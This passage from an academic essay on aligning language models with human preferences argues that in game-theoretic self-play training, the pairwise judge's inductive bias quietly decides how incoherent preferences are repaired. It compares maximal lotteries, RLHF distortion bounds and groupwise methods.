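2. A scalar reward model commits developers to one kind of repair, because its scores always form a ranking.
3. The game can use cyclic preferences as they are, so it seems to need no such commitment.
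4. Training requires a probability for every pair of responses that the policy and its opponent produce, but raters have compared very few of these pairs.
5. The judge supplies the missing probabilities. The raters' answers do not fully determine them, so they depend partly on the judge's inductive bias, which comes from its base model, formula, prompt and training settings.
6. These probabilities can create a cycle, remove one or change its margins, and this can change the equilibrium.
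7. The people who built the judge have therefore made part of the choice between repairs, perhaps without noticing.

Steps 4 to 6 rest on evidence from earlier sections, including the example of the missing comparison between A and C. Munos and colleagues nearly accept step 5 when they write that a preference model can capture any property of human preferences "as much as they are contained in the dataset". The conclusion covers only part of the choice, and the argument does not show how large that part is in any real system.

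### Whether more data would settle every verdict

One reply is that the gap in step 4 is temporary, because with unlimited data the judge would be right about every pair the data might contain. Developers may not need to get close to that limit, since a judge trained on thousands of choices between accurate and inaccurate answers can probably handle a new pair of the same kind without people voting on it.

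This is true of pairs the data covers, and probably of pairs that closely resemble them. But self-play can lead the policy to responses the data never included, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help there.

Theoretical work on the game's benefits often assumes that this problem has been solved. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how well alignment methods serve a population with conflicting preferences. They analyse one prompt at a time, assume that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared, and explicitly set aside the problem of inferring preferences on one prompt from preferences on similar ones. Even with these simplifications, their bound for finite data depends heavily on how often the rarest response appears. If that response appears once in a thousand draws and each person makes one comparison, the bound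 is of little use until well over a million people have taken part.

### A voting rule with known properties

Another reply is that the game does repair incoherent preferences, but does so openly. The Nash policy is a maximal lottery, so anyone can look up the properties of this voting rule and object to them, and developers don't have to hide a value judgment inside a network.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. A maximal lottery always picks a response that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. It also satisfies a probabilistic version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule can meet a short list of such conditions at once. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020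 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy the main conditions when rules may choose by lottery.

An example with five people choosing between colours illustrates how game-theoretic alignment differs from RLHF. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But if every person compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks red first.

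They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. The RLHF policy almost always returned red, and a policy trained by self-play almost always returned blue. When they removed green from the options, the RLHF policy switched to blue, although the population's preferences between red and blue had not changed. With a population whose preferences formed a cycle, the self-play policy returned each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF policy settled on one arbitrarily.

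Gölz and colleagues add a guarantee about how much people value the responses they get. In their model, each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses y over y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where u is that person's value and β measures how reliably choices follow values. At β = 4.6, someone would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. They prove that the game's distortion is at most

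(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 4.6 the distortion is at most 2.34, so the policy delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee more when there are many responses. RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion grows exponentially in β when the policy has to stay near a reference policy.

These results are good support for using the game to settle conflicts between people, but they describe a game played with people's true preferences. In the colour experiment, the training data included about 680 comparisons of each pair, so there were no missing comparisons for a judge to estimate.

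Suppose instead that nobody had compared red with blue. The five people would still prefer red to green by five to none, and blue to green by three to two. A judge trained only on these results would probably rank red above blue, since red did better against green. Red would then beat both other colours in the judged game, and the Nash policy would always return red, just as RLHF did. The lottery would still pick the judge's majority winner, but three of the five people prefer blue to red.

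The same gap undermines independence of irrelevant alternatives. If nobody has compared red with blue, the judge must rely on something else, such as how each did against green or what its base model had already learned. The lottery may satisfy the condition given the judge's probabilities, but the whole system cannot satisfy it for that pair, because the verdict does not come from people's rankings of red and blue.

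### What the voting rule leaves out

Maximal lotteries repair incoherent preferences openly but not neutrally, because they depend on how many people prefer one response to another and don't directly measure how much each person cares. Suppose that 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 4.6, people split almost evenly on every pair, yet A has an average value of 0.19 and every other response has an average of 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound using a population of this kind, with the shares adjusted to make every split exactly even. In that population, collecting one comparison from each of a billion people would not reveal which response is A.

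Supporters also sometimes present the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, leaving ties aside, the Nash policy can return more than one response exactly when no response beats all the others by majority vote. If the same 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always returns it, and the other 49% never get their favourite.

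The paper argues that such winners are rare. If three raters each rank n responses at random and independently, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, and a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. But real raters mostly agree that a clear, correct answer beats a confused one, and such agreement makes winners more common and cycles rarer. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about how often cycles arise in practice.

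### Scalar reward models also guess

A defender of the game could also reply that every method has to extrapolate. Reward models score responses that no rater has seen, so the game is no worse in this respect. It may even be better, because a reward model's scores also contradict some of the comparisons that people did make.

An example from Gölz and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose that 95% of people value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and a and c at 0. At β = 4.6, about 70% of choices between a and b favour a. Against c, a wins 5.1% of the time and b wins 5.9%, because the 5% almost always choose b over c. If almost all the comparisons in the data involve c, a Bradley-Terry model fits its scores mainly to those results and ranks b above a.

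This error is harmful if the reference policy almost never returns c and the trained policy has to stay close to it. Training then mostly selects between a and b, and RLHF selects b, whose average value is about a quarter of a's. A pairwise judge could keep the result of comparing a directly with b, and the game would then select a.

This is a persuasive reason to prefer the game to RLHF, but it does not answer the argument, which is only that the game has not avoided the choice. The game may also make it harder for an outsider to tell what happened. A scalar reward model may score a new response unpredictably, but its comparisons will never form a cycle, and critics have been able to object to that rule because they know what it is. With a pairwise judge, nobody can say in advance whether the comparisons among a new set of responses will form a cycle. If the trained policy then mixes three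 responses, developers may conclude that people disagree about them when the disagreement exists only in the judge's predictions.

### Predicting what people would say

The strongest objection to the argument is that filling in a missing comparison is ordinary prediction, not a choice by the judge. A pollster who estimates one district's vote from the votes in neighbouring districts has not chosen its representative. Likewise, if 40% of people would prefer A to C and the judge returns 69%, its prediction is wrong, and a survey could show this. All prediction depends on inductive bias. The important question is whether that bias leads to accurate predictions, which researchers can test on comparisons withheld from training.

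This seems right wherever people would give a stable answer to the missing question, and in those cases calling the judge's output a value choice is an exaggeration. But if the pollster's estimate replaces the vote, it determines who represents the district. Game training is similar because it treats a guessed probability of 0.6 exactly like a measured one, and the published systems described earlier collected no human comparisons of the pairs that arose in training. A prediction error about A and C can therefore remove a real cycle as effectively as a deliberate decision to ignore it.

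The reply is weaker where no single fact settles what people would say. Armstrong and Mindermann collect several such psychological findings in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. In another, Slovic and Tversky asked people what a rational person would do in a puzzle about gambles, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants then contradicted what they had said before.

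The same could happen with responses from a language model. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B after a quick read, but only 40% of the same people do after ten minutes of checking. A judge told to predict what people would say could correctly return either figure, and the choice determines whether A or B wins. Better prediction would not settle which figure to use, so somebody has to decide which conditions count.

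The people who design the rating task usually make this decision when they set the instructions, the time allowed and the pool of raters. The judge reproduces their decision on familiar pairs. But it may have learned from some raters who checked carefully and others who did not, and its training then determines which group's habits it applies to new pairs. The judge's inductive bias acts fully as a value choice only in this case.

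Presentation order is an easier case because the obvious convention is to randomise it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that choices lead to the same maximal lottery as underlying preferences if indifferent people are equally likely to pick either response, and they suggest randomising the order to make that assumption more plausible. The proof does not cover people who have a real preference but choose differently depending on the order.

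### From behaviour to preference

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a more general result about what behaviour can reveal. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and tries to work out R.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, all of the following explanations fit a person's behaviour perfectly:

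- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple theories, as scientists usually do, does not rule out such explanations. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward together. Once a program can reproduce the behaviour, each of the three explanations takes only a few extra lines, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also barely changes the program's length, so simplicity cannot even distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

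The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about how intricate human biases are. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgments often agree, so the result does not imply that the task is hopeless.

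The theorem gives weaker support than it first appears to for the claim that judges make value choices, because its proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person would behave in every situation. In the preference game, the equivalent would be a judge that perfectly predicted every comparison a person would make. The theorem therefore does not show that predicting comparisons is impossible, or even difficult. The problem it identifies would remain even if the judge had no gaps in its knowledge of those comparisons.

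The result does apply to the step from what raters choose to what they want. Suppose a rater keeps choosing the longer of two summaries. She may value detail, or she may value accuracy and wrongly treat length as a sign of it. Both explanations fit her choices, but only in the second case would a policy that pads its summaries fail to give her what she wants. A stated comparison is better evidence than most behaviour because the rater was asked which response is better and is probably trying to answer. That makes it easy to dismiss the most absurd explanations, such as that she always names the worse summary. But treating her as sincere and competent is itself a normative assumption, even if hardly anyone would dispute her sincerity.

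Munos and colleagues define the game's payoffs by which response a person prefers, then estimate them from what raters choose. This assumes that raters' choices reveal their preferences, before anyone trains a judge. Developers add further assumptions when they correct the judge. Shrinking its verdicts on similar responses, or deleting cycles from its training data as ELSPR does, treats some of the recorded choices as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we cannot tell from the choices alone whether this is correct.

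### Three repairs under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from using "incoherent" for three different problems. A single person may give cyclic answers. People who are each consistent may disagree in a way that produces a cycle when their votes are pooled. Some questions may have no answers, so whether a cycle appears depends on what the judge predicts for them. Each problem could occur without the others. For example, only the first occurs if one inconsistent person answers every question, and only the third could occur if one consistent person answers half of them.

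The game does not correct a cycle in one person's preferences. If a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X with equal strength, a policy trained only on her preferences returns each response a third of the time, and whichever one she gets, by her own ratings she prefers another. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish cycles that come from inconsistent rankings on one criterion from those that come from merging several criteria. It seems reasonable to treat the two differently, because a cycle on a single criterion, such as brevity, is probably a mistake, while a cycle across several may reflect a real difficulty in weighing them.

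The maximal lottery repairs preferences that are incoherent across people, and its defenders are right that it does so by a published rule. The result still depends on who counts as a member of the population. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that the data must come from a representative sample, and a judge trained mostly on the answers of a few prolific raters would give the lottery votes that misrepresent the population.

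The argument that repair is moved to the judge applies most directly to comparisons that raters were never asked to make, because the judge's inductive bias determines the answers and no published rule describes that bias. Filling in these answers can also affect conflicts between people. If one group of raters compared X with Y and another compared Y with Z, a judge that infers the result for X against Z has combined the views of two groups that may disagree, without applying any voting rule.

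If each person answers one question, we usually cannot tell from the pooled votes whether a cycle comes from inconsistent individuals or from disagreement between consistent ones. Gölz and colleagues note that with two or more answers from each person, an elaborate voting rule could use the connections between those answers to extract more information about what people value. The standard game uses only the overall win rate for each pair, so it ignores these connections, and their lower bound on its distortion still holds.

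### Making each repair explicit

Developers could bring these choices into the open in several ways, but no single method covers all of them.

| Method | Conflicts within one person | Conflicts between people | Unasked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rubric | Partly explicit, if it gives each criterion a weight | Explicit only if it states whose criteria count | Partly explicit, since a model still has to apply it |
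| Separate judge for each rater | Easier to detect, but not resolved | Explicit, because developers must choose a rule for combining the judges | Still hidden, and larger because each judge has less data |
| Fresh human comparisons | Visible only if the same person compares all the pairs | Still needs a voting rule | Explicit for the pairs that people compare |

A written rubric is most useful for conflicts between criteria. If it weights accuracy twice as heavily as brevity, anyone can object to the weighting. It also gives a reason for each verdict on a new pair, which a reader can check against the responses. But a model still has to decide how accurate or brief each response is, and its bias affects those decisions. Some preference cycles remained even when Zhang and colleagues had their judge assess each criterion separately.

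Training a separate judge for each rater would show where raters conflict before any rule resolves those conflicts, but few raters compare enough responses to train one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a compromise that works with groups and needs only one comparison from each user. Developers list the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. The method trains one policy that can respond differently depending on a user's groups. It aims to ensure that, within every group, no fixed way of responding beats this policy by much.

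Giving different groups different responses can remove a conflict that no single policy for everyone could resolve. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any fixed mixture gives an average value of one half. A policy that chooses according to each user's group can give 1. One experiment used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated the training comparisons from those ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under the ordinary game, which correspond to about 93% and 78% of the value of that group's best fixed choice.

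The method makes its treatment of conflicts between people unusually clear, since anyone can read the list of groups and ask who is missing. A judge also never has to guess which of two responses people prefer, because people can be asked about any pair on a fixed list. Brodkey and colleagues show that it helps to ask about responses the current policy is likely to return. Their guarantee then requires a number of comparisons that grows with m − 1, where m is the number of responses, rather than with m(m − 1)/2, as when the pairs are chosen at random. For 100 responses, these expressions equal 99 and 4,950.

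Even the less demanding version needs a lot of data. With six responses, ten groups and 95% confidence, it takes about 4 million comparisons to guarantee that no fixed rival wins more than 55% of the time within a group that makes up a tenth of users. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but this figure is for one prompt with a fixed list of six responses. A language model has to write new text in response to prompts that nobody anticipated, so developers who used this method for general alignment would still need a model to generalize people's comparisons from one prompt to another.
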